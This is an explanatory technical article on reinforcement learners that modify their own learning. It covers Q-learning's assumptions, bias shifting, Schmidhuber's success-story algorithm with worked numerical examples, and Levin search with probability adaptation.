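# Reinforcement learners that modify their own learning: how they work, what they gain and where they are limited

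## What does it mean for a learner to change how it learns?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) improves its behaviour by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later, without being shown the correct action. In most such programs, a designer writes the procedure that makes these adjustments, and it stays fixed while the program runs. A self-modifying reinforcement learner can also change that procedure, or the representation the procedure works on, based on its own experience. Researchers have built such learners since the 1990s, first as small programs assembled from a few primitive instructions and more recently as language-model agents that edit their own code.

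Every fixed learning procedure rests on assumptions about the world, and a learner that cannot change its procedure cannot change those assumptions either. This is the initial reason for building learners that can modify their own learning. How much self-modification helps is harder to say, and depends on what the learner changes.

### The loop and a fixed update rule

At each time step the learner observes the state of its environment and takes an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The policy is the modifiable part of the learner that determines which action it takes next. In the usual notation, which Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, set out at the start of their review, a policy maps each state to a probability for each action, and the learner's goal is to maximise the expected return:

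$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the next reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

An update rule is the procedure that turns experience into changes of the policy. The standard example is Q-learning, for which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave a full convergence proof. A Q-learner keeps a table with one number, $Q(x,a)$, for every state $x$ and action $a$. The number estimates the discounted reward from taking $a$ in $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the learner has taken $a$ in $x$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $y$, it replaces the old entry:

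$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b)\bigr]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far new evidence shifts the old estimate. Suppose the entry is 0.4, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 0.5. The new entry is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 0.505. To act well, the learner picks the action with the highest entry for its current state.

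Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1. The proof requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state and action, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite), and experience in which the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. As long as these conditions hold, the way the learner chooses its actions doesn't affect the values the table converges to.

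Only the values in the table change. The formula, including its maximum and discount factor, stays the same at every step. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments* (Bossens, 2020) counts this static way of learning among the biases of reinforcement learners.

### What such a rule takes for granted

The best known condition is the Markov assumption, that the current observation contains all the information from the past that matters for the future. The proof for Q-learning needs this assumption because the table is indexed only by the current observation and action.

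The proof also requires a stable environment, in which the probable consequences of taking a given action in a given state don't change over time. Khetarpal and colleagues point out that there are two ways to describe an environment that violates this condition. Either its rules change over time, or its rules stay the same and something the learner cannot observe has changed. Under the second description, an unstable environment is one with hidden state, and the first two assumptions tend to fail together.

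Dividing experience into episodes with resets is more a common practice than a theoretical requirement. Watkins and Dayan use "episode" to mean a single step of experience, and their steps need not be consecutive. In a typical experiment, the learner starts each episode from a standard position, and a time limit ends hopeless attempts. Bossens contrasts this with a continual lifetime, during which anything that happens may affect what happens later. If the learner wanders into a barren corridor during such a lifetime, it has to find its own way out because there is no reset.

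The designer must also know roughly how long consequences take to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so the learner effectively ignores it. Delays also matter when a learner evaluates its past progress. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, asked how a learner should tell whether its reward intake is improving. It needs an earlier moment to compare with, and there is no obvious choice when the delays are unknown.

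Finally, the usual objective counts rewards and steps but leaves out the time that the learner spends computing updates and trying out policies. Schmidhuber and colleagues objected to this omission and to the reliance on infinite experience. No proof shows that Q-learning converges within any given finite time, even in a Markov environment, and this is a serious gap for a learner with one limited life.

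### Two cells that look alike

One of these assumptions fails, for example, in a world of two cells that look the same to the learner. The learner alternates between the cells regardless of its actions. In the first cell, "left" earns 1 and "right" earns 0; in the second, the rewards are reversed. Such an environment, in which different situations can look the same to the learner, is called partially observable.

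A learner without memory has only one thing to decide, the probability $p$ of going left. It earns $p$ on average in the first cell and $1-p$ in the second, which comes to 0.5 per step for every $p$. A firm habit does no better than a coin flip. The value table offers no hint either. If the learner explores at random, half of its left moves fall in each cell, so "left" earns 0.5 on average, and so does "right". (If the table also counts the discounted future, both values settle at $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 for a discount factor of 0.9. It is still a tie.)

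A learner needs only one bit of memory to earn 1. Its last move and reward show which cell it was in. If it moved left and got a reward, or moved right and got none, it was in the first cell. It stores that bit, infers that it is now in the other cell, and makes the move that is rewarded there. At worst, it misses the reward on the first step.

A Q-learner that uses its table to choose moves while it is still learning can do worse than 0.5. Suppose both moves start with a value of 0.5, the step size is 0.1, and future rewards are ignored. The learner always takes the move with the higher value and goes left in a tie.

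- It goes left in the first cell, earns 1, and the value of "left" rises to 0.55.
- It therefore goes left in the second cell, earns nothing, and the value drops to 0.495.
- "Right", at 0.5, is now ahead, so it goes right in the first cell, earns nothing, and that value drops to 0.45.
- "Left" is ahead again, just as the learner reaches the second cell.

Every move from the second step on is wrong, and the two values shrink in turn without changing the pattern. Random exploratory moves would occasionally break it. A different step size would not get the learner above 0.5, because a move that has just been rewarded keeps or gains value, so the learner repeats it, and in this world that move always fails the next time.

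Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, analysed a similar environment. It has two states that look alike and payoffs of $R$ and $-R$, and a wrong move leaves the learner where it is. Always making the same move earns $R$ at most once and $-R$ on every later step. Choosing by coin flip averages 0, and strict alternation earns $R$ on every step after at most one loss. Since $R$ can be arbitrarily large, confusing just two states can lower the reward by any amount, so such algorithms cannot be relied on to degrade gracefully as observations get worse. Singh and colleagues also showed that Q-learning still converges here under a fixed exploratory policy, but to values that average over the hidden states, in proportions that depend on how the learner behaved while learning. Q-learning therefore loses one of its main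 attractions, which is that the values it learns do not depend on how it explores.

Larger problems show the same thing. Schmidhuber and colleagues built a maze with 952 free fields and ran several versions of Q-learning on it. The version that could tell all the fields apart found the goal after 694,933 steps on average. Another could observe only whether the four neighbouring fields were blocked, and a third received its five most recent instructions as input. Neither of these solved the maze within a billion steps. The third version's input gave it a form of memory, which required a table covering 37,449 possible inputs but evidently did not help.

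Better remedies for partial observability exist. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, one can search for the best memoryless policy, give the learner a finite memory, or have it build a model of the hidden states. Each approach has drawbacks. Singh and colleagues object that methods that estimate hidden states usually assume the number of states in advance and can need a lot of data. In each case, the designer, not the learner, must first suspect that something is hidden and then choose the remedy.

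### Inductive bias, and shifting it

What the designer has put in is generally called inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before the data distinguish between them. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, studied it in programs that learn concepts from labelled examples. They noted that without any bias, such a program can do no better than guess how to classify examples it has not seen. They called a bias strong if it leaves few hypotheses to consider, and appropriate to the extent that it leads to correct conclusions.

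In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, Gordon and Desjardins (1995) describe a program that must learn which blocks are stable on a table. It has seen a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. If the program prefers size and colour, it may conclude that small blue blocks are stable. If it can use only shape, it may conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit the data, and testing a small blue sphere will show which is better. Gordon and Desjardins distinguish representational bias, which determines the hypotheses the program can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it considers them. Both biases hinder the learner in the two-cell world. Its representation makes the action depend only on the current observation, which excludes every good policy, and its procedure misleads it by favouring whatever was just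 rewarded.

A learner that starts with hardly any bias, to avoid this trouble, has a large space to search. In the maze, the 37,449 inputs are the possible histories of up to five instructions drawn from a set of eight; histories of up to ten would number about 1.2 billion. Bossens therefore describes the ideal learner as one that is open to a wide set of functions and, over a long life, shifts its bias towards those that its environment rewards.

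Utgoff proposed that a program could shift its own bias. He and Mitchell put all the bias into the language in which the program describes concepts. If no description in that language fits all the labelled examples, and the trainer has labelled them correctly, the language must be inadequate and the program should extend it. They worked through a case from symbolic integration by hand. One solution method succeeds on the integrals of $\cos^5 x$ and $\cos^7 x$. A program could add the term "5 or 7" to its language. It could also trace the successful solution backwards to find what each step needed, which would show that the method works whenever $(c-1)/2$ is an integer, where $c$ is the exponent. This condition defines an odd number, a term the language had lacked. The second extension also covers exponents that were not in the examples. *Adjusting Bias in Concept Learning* (Utgoff, 1983)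 reported on an implementation. The title of a later chapter, Utgoff's *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1986), supplied the phrase that Schmidhuber and colleagues adopted for reinforcement learning.

Utgoff and Mitchell expected many of the proposed extensions to be wrong, so a program would have to adopt new terms tentatively and be able to backtrack. This need is greater in reinforcement learning. A concept learner can prove that its language is inadequate when the examples contradict every description it can form. A reinforcement learner with an average reward of 0.5 has no comparable proof that it could do better, because 0.5 may be the highest average possible. It can only find out by changing something and checking whether the reward goes up.

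Shifting bias helps only in a world with some regularity. Gordon and Desjardins cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learner beats another on average when all possible problems count equally. Schmidhuber and colleagues describe a similar limit, that experience with one task helps with the next only if the solutions have something in common. Gordon and Desjardins write that "a bias shifting system is itself just another bias," since it assumes that changes that have helped so far will keep helping.

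### What changes, who changes it, and when

Researchers use "self-modification" for changes of very different depth. The two-cell world can serve to compare them.

| What changes | An example in the two-cell world | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A setting of the update rule, such as the step size | The step size goes from 0.1 to 0.5 | A learner that follows its table still earns at most 0.5 |
| The update rule | After a success the rule puts the other move ahead; after a failure it puts the same move ahead | 1 per step, after at most one loss |
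| The representation | The table gains one more input, a bit for the last cell | Ordinary Q-learning can now learn to earn 1 |
| The procedure that makes the changes | The learner cuts its trial of each candidate change from 1,000 steps to 50 | No gain by itself, but a good change may turn up sooner |

The new update rule in the second row succeeds without added memory because it stores what the learner needs to remember in the value table. The boundary between the representation and the update rule therefore depends partly on how we choose to describe the learner. The rule is also useless in other worlds. If the same move were always rewarded, for example, the rule would make the learner abandon that move after every success. A learner that can make deeper changes to how it learns has more ways to escape its designer's mistakes and to introduce new ones.

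The change may come from outside the learner. An outer loop is a separate optimisation process that improves an update rule by training many learners with it. Khetarpal and colleagues describe the usual protocol for meta-learning (using experience to improve how a system learns), in which meta-training on tasks from one distribution is followed by meta-testing on tasks from a distribution that should be similar. Machine-discovered update rules typically come from this process. It can compare rules over many learners' lifetimes, which averages out luck, but the designer must be able to supply training environments that resemble the one the learner will end up in.

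A learner that modifies itself has much less evidence for judging each change. Schmidhuber and colleagues stress that the learner has only one life and cannot rerun it, so each change yields a single training example, the reward per unit of time since the learner made it. But this evidence comes from the environment in which the learner has to perform, including any features the designer failed to foresee.

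The distinction between outer loops and self-modification only loosely matches the distinction between change before the learner's life and change during it. Meta-gradient methods, for instance, run an outer optimisation alongside a working learner and adjust the settings of its update rule as it goes. Gordon and Desjardins distinguish static bias, which stays fixed once learning begins, from dynamic bias, which can shift during learning. They count as dynamic even a program that merely moves to the next item on a list of biases drawn up beforehand, which changes during its life although its designer made all the decisions earlier.

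Learners also differ in how many levels of their learning can change. Gordon and Desjardins picture learning as a search among hypotheses, with a search among biases above it and a search among "meta-biases" above that; they knew of no system with more than three tiers. Bossens, writing 25 years later, found that meta-learning in deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses large neural networks) had mostly stopped at one level above the ordinary learner, where a fixed optimiser tunes a small part of the policy. His proposal, active adaptive perception, lets the learner decide how and when to modify the network through which it interprets its observations. Instead of stacking levels, a learner can use a self-modifying policy, whose actions include operations that change the policy itself. These operations can alter the probability of further such operations, so no level is fixed merely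 because of its position.

### When has a system learned to learn?

A learner may change its own update rule without improving, or improve for unrelated reasons, such as the environment becoming easier for a while. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore reserve the term "learning to learn" for a system that evaluates and compares learning methods, measures how much early learning helps later learning, and uses these evaluations to select useful strategies and discard others. They exclude improvement that comes from luck, or that happens without these measurements or without an explicit method for turning them into better learning strategies.

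Plain Q-learning fails the criterion, however well it performs, because it never compares its update rule with anything. A Q-learner whose step size shrinks on a fixed schedule also fails, as does a learner that rewrites its update rule at random and keeps every version. The success-story algorithm is designed to meet the criterion. It undoes earlier self-changes unless reward per unit of time has risen since they were made. The credit for a change includes the reward collected after later changes that the first may have helped make possible. The time the learner spends on learning and testing counts against the change.

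Outer loops are harder to classify. The process as a whole compares update rules and discards the poor ones. If it scores each rule over a learner's entire life, it arguably also measures how early learning affects later learning. But once the designer freezes the winning rule and deploys it, the learner that runs it does not measure this effect. A system can therefore pass the test during development and fail it in use, so it helps to ask which stage someone means when they say that a learner "has learned to learn".

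The people who proposed this criterion had a stake in it, because they also built the method it fits. They say in a note that no previous approach had evaluated policy changes by their long-term effect on later learning, measured by how fast reward comes in. The criterion also covers only the mechanism, so a system that measures carefully but acts on noisy measurements can meet it while getting worse. It is still a useful filter, because it directs attention to how a system decides whether to keep a change (its acceptance rule), which much of the looser talk of self-improvement leaves out.

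### Where ordinary learning stops

Every reinforcement learner changes itself in some sense. When a Q-learner updates an entry in its table, it changes how it will act, which changes the experience it gathers and what it learns next. A useful definition of self-modifying learners must require more than this, or it would include every reinforcement learner.

Authors differ on what separates ordinary learning from changing how one learns. Bossens distinguishes values, which adapt in any reinforcement learner, from the learning mechanism, which usually does not. Khetarpal and colleagues identify meta-learning by its protocol, which has separate training and testing phases. Gordon and Desjardins concede that a "flat" system with a single level could behave exactly like a tiered one. They keep the tiers mainly because they make a program easier to design and debug, and on that view the boundary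 lies in how the engineer describes the program. Schmidhuber and colleagues go furthest, seeing no built-in difference between learning, "metalearning" and "metametalearning". They call every modification of the policy a shift of inductive bias and treat learning algorithms as actions like any others.

Bossens's distinction is the most useful for comparing actual systems, once changes to the representation are also counted as self-modification. A learner modifies its own learning when its experience changes the update rule, the rule's settings, the representation it works on, or the procedure that makes such changes. In ordinary parameter learning, a fixed update rule changes only the values it was built to adjust. In the two-cell world, flipping the memory bit from step to step is ordinary operation, and learning which move goes with which value of the bit is ordinary learning. The step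 by which the learner acquired the bit would be self-modification. A scheduled decline in the step size is not self-modification, because it follows a timetable and does not depend on experience.

The kinds of change can be hard to distinguish. For example, the altered update rule in the table turned stored values into a memory, and an observer who saw only the behaviour could not say which kind of change had taken place. Every design also keeps something fixed. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that their system starts with an initial bias, consisting of its internal state and the actions available to it, and that it can improve only if these allow some modification that speeds up reward in the given environment. They argue that this assumes much less than the Markov assumption does. Even if this assumption holds, the learner has only one life, and at every step it must decide from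 the rewards that follow a change whether to keep it.

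## How does the success-story algorithm decide which changes to keep?

A learner with one life cannot rerun it without a given change, so it has to judge the change by the reward that comes afterwards. This has to include reward that arrives after later changes, because an early change may bring no reward by itself and still make a later change possible. In the two-cell world, for example, the memory bit brings no reward until the learner has worked out which move goes with which value of the bit.

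The success-story algorithm handles both difficulties with one rule. It credits a change with all the reward from shortly before the change up to the present, and keeps the change only if the average reward over that period is higher than the averages over longer periods that began earlier.

### How the method came about

The idea grew out of several attempts that lacked such a rule. *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, proposed evolving programs by mutation and recombination, evolving better ways of mutating and recombining on a level above, and adding further levels without limit. It also sketched mechanisms that work on themselves and so need no separate levels. According to the abstract, the experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference, and the available computers were too weak to make one likely.

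Besides the lack of computing power, the thesis had no convincing way to assign credit to self-changes, as Schmidhuber (1994) later concluded in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*. He had since built a neural network that could in principle run its own weight-change procedure, but he trained it by gradient descent, which can get stuck in local optima and needs training sequences that repeat exactly. In September 1994 he tried something simpler. A search procedure tested candidate programs, and whenever one succeeded, he slightly raised the probability of the instructions it contained. The results looked good, at first glance better than those he later published with the new method, but nothing justified the size or direction of these adjustments. He credits his dissatisfaction with this for leading him to the new method.

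The first version, called "incremental self-improvement", appeared in November 1994 and was revised in January 1995. The rule for keeping changes was then called "Environment-Independent Reinforcement Acceleration" before it became the success-story algorithm (Schmidhuber, 2020, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*).

The 1994 and 1997 versions differ in what they evaluate and when. The 1994 version evaluated individual self-modification programs, which are sequences of instructions that change the policy and mark their own end. A fixed top-level routine compared reward rates after every instruction, except while such a program was running. The 1997 version that Schmidhuber and colleagues describe runs evaluations only occasionally, and each one covers everything the learner has changed since the last. This version also hardly restricts what makes the changes. A single action may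 be an entire neural-network training procedure or a call to a variant of Q-learning, and the algorithm treats the resulting changes like any others.

The method has seen limited later use. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, a 2019 manuscript, used it to decide which changes to keep in a maze learner's neural perception module. Schmidhuber later developed a design that requires a proof before each change, and his *Goedel Machines* describes the older algorithm's purely empirical measure of usefulness as a weakness.

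### The basic cycle

The algorithm needs a clock, a running total of reward, and a stack, which is a list where the last item added is the first to come off. Two kinds of item go on the stack. One is a copy of some part of the policy as it was just before a change. The other is a checkpoint, which records a time and the total reward up to that time. (The 1997 paper calls it a "tag".)

The learner then repeats the following cycle for the rest of its life:

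1. It acts according to its current policy until it selects an action that would change the policy or until an evaluation is due.
2. If it is about to change the policy, it first puts copies of the affected parts on the stack and then makes the change.
3. If an evaluation is due, the algorithm computes the average reward per step since the newest checkpoint and compares it with the average since the checkpoint before that. If there is no earlier checkpoint, it uses the average over the learner's whole life.
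4. If the newer average is higher, the algorithm adds a checkpoint for the present moment and the learner carries on.
5. If it is not higher, the algorithm takes every saved copy above the newest checkpoint off the stack, puts the old values back into the policy, removes that checkpoint, and returns to step 3 with the next one down. If no checkpoint is left, it adds a new one and stops.

The stack stores the old values of only the parts that changed, not the whole policy. To undo three changes to the same part, the algorithm restores the three old values in reverse order, ending with the value from before the first change.

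The test counts time spent learning, evaluating and undoing changes, so a change that takes a lot of computation can fail for that reason alone.

In the published procedure, the algorithm never undoes changes the learner made before its first evaluation, although the learner can still overwrite them with new changes. This is because the algorithm adds a checkpoint without testing anything when it finds none on the stack, and it never removes anything below it. An evaluation before the first change would prevent this. The 1994 version avoided the problem by comparing even the earliest self-modification program with the lifetime average.

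### The criterion

Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$ be the times of the checkpoints that remain when the undoing stops, just before the algorithm adds the new one. The success-story criterion is:

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

Each fraction is the learner's average reward per step over a stretch of time that ends now. The first stretch covers the learner's whole life, the next begins at the oldest surviving checkpoint, and so on up to the newest. The chain holds if the average is higher for each later starting point.

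All the stretches end at the present, so they overlap, and reward that arrives after the tenth change also raises the average for the first nine. This lets the method credit a change for making later success possible. A change that earned nothing at the time can survive because of what the learner later built on it. Recent work on self-improving agents uses a similar idea. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify further by the success of their descendants instead of their own scores.

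### A worked example

Suppose the learner's evaluations happen at steps 100, 200, 300 and 500, when its total reward is 10, 30, 60 and 75. The learner makes some changes to its policy between consecutive evaluations. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that undoing changes takes no time.

| Step | Total reward | Average since the newest checkpoint | Average it must exceed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
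| 100 | 10 | none yet | none yet | Checkpoint at 100 |
| 200 | 30 | 0.20 since 100 | 0.15 over the whole life | Keep; checkpoint at 200 |
| 300 | 60 | 0.30 since 200 | 0.25 since 100 | Keep; checkpoint at 300 |
| 500 | 75 | 0.075 since 300 | 0.15 since 200 | Undo the changes made after 300 |
| 500 | 75 | 0.15 since 200 | 0.1625 since 100 | Undo the changes made between 200 and 300 |
| 500 | 75 | 0.1625 since 100 | 0.15 over the whole life | Keep; checkpoint at 500 |

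At step 300 the full chain is 0.20 < 0.25 < 0.30, so the algorithm keeps all the current changes. Reward then falls to almost nothing. At step 500 the algorithm removes two layers of changes and stops at the third, which leaves the policy as it was at step 200.

The learner made the second layer of discarded changes between steps 200 and 300, when it earned 0.30 reward per step, the highest rate of its life. The algorithm discards them because it judges them on the whole stretch from step 200 to step 500, which includes the lean period. This may misjudge them. Perhaps the changes made after step 300 did all the damage, and reward would have recovered under the policy of step 300 once they were gone. The algorithm doesn't check for a recovery, because it tests the older layer immediately after removing the newer one, on the same reward record. But the older changes may also have exhausted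 some source of reward, or led the learner to make the bad changes that followed. Evidence from a single life can't distinguish between these explanations.

Evaluating a few steps later can also change the outcome. Suppose a reward of 50 was already due at step 510. If the algorithm had evaluated its changes then instead of at step 500, the total reward would have been 125, with averages per step of 0.310 since step 300 and 0.306 since step 200, and it would have kept every change.

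### Why two checkpoints are enough

The criterion covers every surviving checkpoint, but each test compares only the newest two. In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber states as fact that this comparison is enough. The reason is easiest to see on a graph of total reward against time.

If straight lines connect the starting point and the surviving checkpoints in order on the graph, the slope of each line is the average reward per step between its two ends. At step 300 in the example, the slopes are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. Each line is steeper than the one before it, so the connected lines form a convex curve.

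Now let $t''$ and $t'$ be the newest two checkpoints, with $t'' < t'$. The average since $t''$ is a weighted mean of two other averages, one for the segment from $t''$ to $t'$ and one for the stretch from $t'$ to now:

$$\frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''} = w\,\frac{R(t')-R(t'')}{t'-t''} + (1-w)\,\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'}, \qquad w = \frac{t'-t''}{t-t''}$$

The test passes exactly when reward has come faster since $t'$ than it did between $t''$ and $t'$, because the average rate since $t''$ is a weighted mean of those two rates. This means the new segment of the line is steeper than the one before it.

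The line is always convex, which can be shown by induction. It starts as a single segment, which is trivially convex. The algorithm adds a point only if the new segment is steeper than the last, which keeps the line convex, and removing points from the end also keeps it convex. On a convex line, a straight path to the present is flatter from an earlier point than from a later one, and the slopes of these paths are the fractions in the criterion. A single comparison at the end of the line is therefore enough to ensure that the whole chain of inequalities holds.

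At step 500, the segment from 300 to 500 has a slope of 0.075, below the 0.30 of the segment before it, so the algorithm removes the checkpoint at 300. The segment from 200 to 500 then has a slope of 0.15, below the preceding segment's 0.20, so the algorithm removes the checkpoint at 200 too. The segment from 100 to 500 has a slope of 0.1625, above the preceding segment's 0.10, so the line is convex again.

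The graph also shows why old changes tend to be safe. The algorithm would undo the surviving changes in the example only if reward stopped completely from step 500 to step 750, when the average since step 100 would be down to 0.10. A longer period of high reward takes a longer period without reward to cancel. Schmidhuber saw the same pattern in his 1994 experiments, where the algorithm rarely went back further than the ten most recent surviving self-modification programs. When the stack held 120 entries, the oldest 100 looked likely to last for the learner's whole life.

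### What the method assumes

Nothing in these calculations refers to what the learner observed or to the state of the environment. The algorithm uses only the times and reward totals, so it makes no difference whether two situations look alike or whether the current observation says enough about the past. For this reason the criterion needs no Markov assumption. The chain of inequalities holds after every evaluation in any environment, because the algorithm removes changes until it does, if necessary until only the untested ones at the bottom of the stack remain. (What this says about future reward is a separate matter.)

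To use the chain as a guide, the learner has to make one inductive assumption, that changes which have survived every evaluation so far will remain useful. Schmidhuber and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and rely on it only until the next evaluation, when the algorithm tests each surviving change again.

The assumption can fail by coincidence. The 1994 report warns that the system never has proof that a particular self-change caused an increase in reward. A footnote adds that you might be punished tomorrow for scratching your ear ten years ago, and would have no chance of discovering why. Schmidhuber expects such mistakes to do limited harm, because a harmful change typically survives only when later, better changes more than make up for it, and the learner can still reverse it with a new self-change. This is reasonable, but because changes are stored on a stack, the algorithm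 can undo them only in reverse order. Removing an old mistake while keeping the good changes above it therefore requires a further change by the learner itself.

Undoing a change also restores only the policy. If a bad change has led the learner into a corridor with no rewards, the algorithm restores the old probabilities but does not move the learner out of the corridor.

### When the environment changes

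Since the algorithm measures only reward and time, it credits or blames changes for anything else that affected reward. Suppose the environment yields steadily more reward regardless of what the learner does. The graph of total reward then curves upwards, every test passes, and useless changes survive along with good ones. Mildly harmful changes survive too, as long as the general improvement outweighs the harm.

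A lasting drop in reward creates a different problem. The learner from the worked example now has checkpoints at 100 and 500. If its policy brings in only 0.04 per step after step 500, a change that doubles this to 0.08 is an improvement, but the algorithm undoes it. If the learner makes the change at once and the next evaluation comes at step 600, the total is 83, which gives an average of 0.08 since step 500 and 0.146 since step 100. A later evaluation would also reject the change, because its average has to exceed the 0.1625 of the previous segment. If reward instead stays at 0.04 and evaluations are frequent, the algorithm also discards the changes it had kept since step 100, at around step 917. An improvement to 0.08 can survive only after step 1,375, when the lifetime average has fallen to that level. Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that their method makes little sense where reward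 constantly falls no matter what the learner does, but a single lasting drop is enough to make it reject good changes for a long time.

In the 1994 report, Schmidhuber answers the objection about changing tasks by arguing that, from the learner's point of view, there is only one task, which is to collect as much reward as possible over its life. The learner cannot determine whether a fall in reward comes from outside or is a late effect of its own earlier actions. Without further knowledge, he argues, it can only keep the strategy with the best overall results so far. He expects the algorithm to undo changes in reverse order until what remains is useful for both the old task and the new one. Something like this happened in one of the 1997 maze experiments, where the algorithm undid changes that fitted one goal too closely and so sped up the search for the next.

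Schmidhuber is right that the reward record alone cannot tell the two causes apart, but a learner could, for instance, give less weight to reward from the distant past. This would assume that old experience goes out of date, whereas the success-story algorithm assumes that it does not. Because Schmidhuber chose to weight reward from the learner's whole life equally, the learner recovers slowly after a downturn.

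### Choosing when to evaluate

The success-story algorithm always keeps whatever has had the best long-term reward rate so far. Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that this looks greedy, but reply that the learner can adjust when evaluations happen. No fixed schedule of evaluations is right for every environment when the delays between actions and rewards are unknown. Because the policy can influence the timing of evaluations and the learner can change its policy, it can learn how long to wait before an evaluation.

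The two-cell world shows how much depends on when evaluations happen. A learner that cannot tell the cells apart earns 0.5 per step for its first 100 steps, and an evaluation at step 100 leaves a checkpoint. The learner then acquires the memory bit but still earns 0.5 because it does not yet use it. Just after step 200, a second change lets the bit control its moves, and it starts earning 1 per step. An evaluation at step 200 would have compared 0.5 with 0.5, found no increase and removed the bit, leaving the second change with no bit to use. If the next evaluation comes at step 300 instead, the average since step 100 is 0.75, which exceeds the lifetime average of 0.67, so the algorithm keeps both changes.

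For this reason the learner has an instruction that ends a sequence of self-changes and sets the time of the next evaluation. In the 1994 version, no evaluation takes place until the learner executes this instruction. Two things make it hard for a learner to protect its changes forever by never ending the sequence. Every instruction keeps a small minimum probability, so the expected delay is finite, and the time spent waiting counts in the averages like any other time.

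After the sequence ends, the 1997 version waits for a certain number of further nonzero rewards before the evaluation. The instruction's argument determines that number. This suits an environment where rewards are rare, because each evaluation is then based on at least a few of them. However, if a change stops the rewards altogether, the evaluations also stop until the remaining randomness in the learner's behaviour happens to produce a reward again. The 1994 version would have detected such a change quickly, because it compared reward rates after every instruction once a sequence had ended.

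Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, makes the stronger claim that the method automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The design allows for this, but the 1997 paper gives limited support. In its experiment with a sequence of function-learning problems, the experimenters fixed the wait before each evaluation at five nonzero rewards, so the learner controlled only when each sequence of changes ended. The idea is also somewhat circular, because a self-change that lengthens the wait has to pass the same test as any other change, at a time that depends on the learner's current policy. If the early evaluations come too soon, they can remove the changes that would have taught the learner to wait.

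## What operations does the learner use to change itself?

The success-story algorithm selects which changes to keep but doesn't make them. Schmidhuber and colleagues combined it with two very different methods for making changes. In adaptive Levin search, the learner has one powerful operation, which searches through whole programs and then adjusts the preferences that guide the search. The learner cannot change how this operation works. In incremental self-improvement, the learner has several weak operations, including one that slightly raises a single probability, and these operations can change their own probabilities.

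### Levin search

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, searches for a program that solves a problem, such as a list of moves that leads through a maze, when the learner can recognise a solution. It gives each candidate program running time in proportion to the program's probability, so that one stuck in an endless loop does not prevent the learner from trying the others.

The designer supplies a set of instructions and a table $P$, in which $P_{ij}$ is the probability of choosing instruction $b_j$ at position $i$ of a program. The probability of a program $q$, written $D_P(q)$, is the product of the probabilities of its instructions. At first all instructions are equally likely, so short programs are more probable than long ones. With nine instructions to choose from, a program of one instruction has a probability of 1/9, and a program of two has a probability of 1/81.

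The search runs in phases, and the time budget doubles from one phase to the next. In a phase with budget $T$, the search stops program $q$ after $D_P(q)\,T$ steps. If the budget is 162,000 steps, a program of one instruction gets 18,000 steps, a program of two gets 2,000, a program of three gets about 222, and a program of four would get about 25. In the maze experiments of Schmidhuber and colleagues, the search runs a program only when its share is at least 200 steps, so a program of four instructions can't run until a later phase.

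Without this minimum share, it's easy to work out how long the search takes. If $q$ solves the problem in $t$ steps, the search finds it as soon as the budget reaches $t/D_P(q)$. Because budgets double, the first sufficient budget is less than twice that, and all the earlier phases together take less time than the last one. The total is therefore below

$$\frac{4\,t}{D_P(q)},$$

provided that the probabilities of all the programs add up to at most 1. The factor $4/D_P(q)$ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. Levin search therefore needs at most a constant multiple of the time that the best program needs, for a broad class of problems. But the constant can be enormous. For a program of four instructions it is about 26,000, and for a program of ten it is about 14 billion.

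### Raising the probability of what worked

Plain Levin search learns nothing from a solved problem and begins the next one with the same table. Schmidhuber and colleagues added a procedure called Adapt, which changes the table whenever the search finds a solution $q$. For each position $i$ in the successful program, it sets

$$P_{ij} \leftarrow \begin{cases} P_{ij} + \gamma\,(1-P_{ij}) & \text{if } b_j \text{ is the instruction at position } i \text{ of } q,\\ (1-\gamma)\,P_{ij} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

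The learning rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The probabilities at each position still add up to 1, because the successful instruction gains the probability that the others lose.

Suppose there are nine instructions, $\gamma$ is 0.2, and the search has found a solution with four instructions. The probability of each instruction in the solution rises from 0.111 to 0.289. The whole program becomes about 46 times as likely, so the search would find it in about a forty-sixth of the time. A program that shares its first two instructions with the solution becomes about four times as likely.

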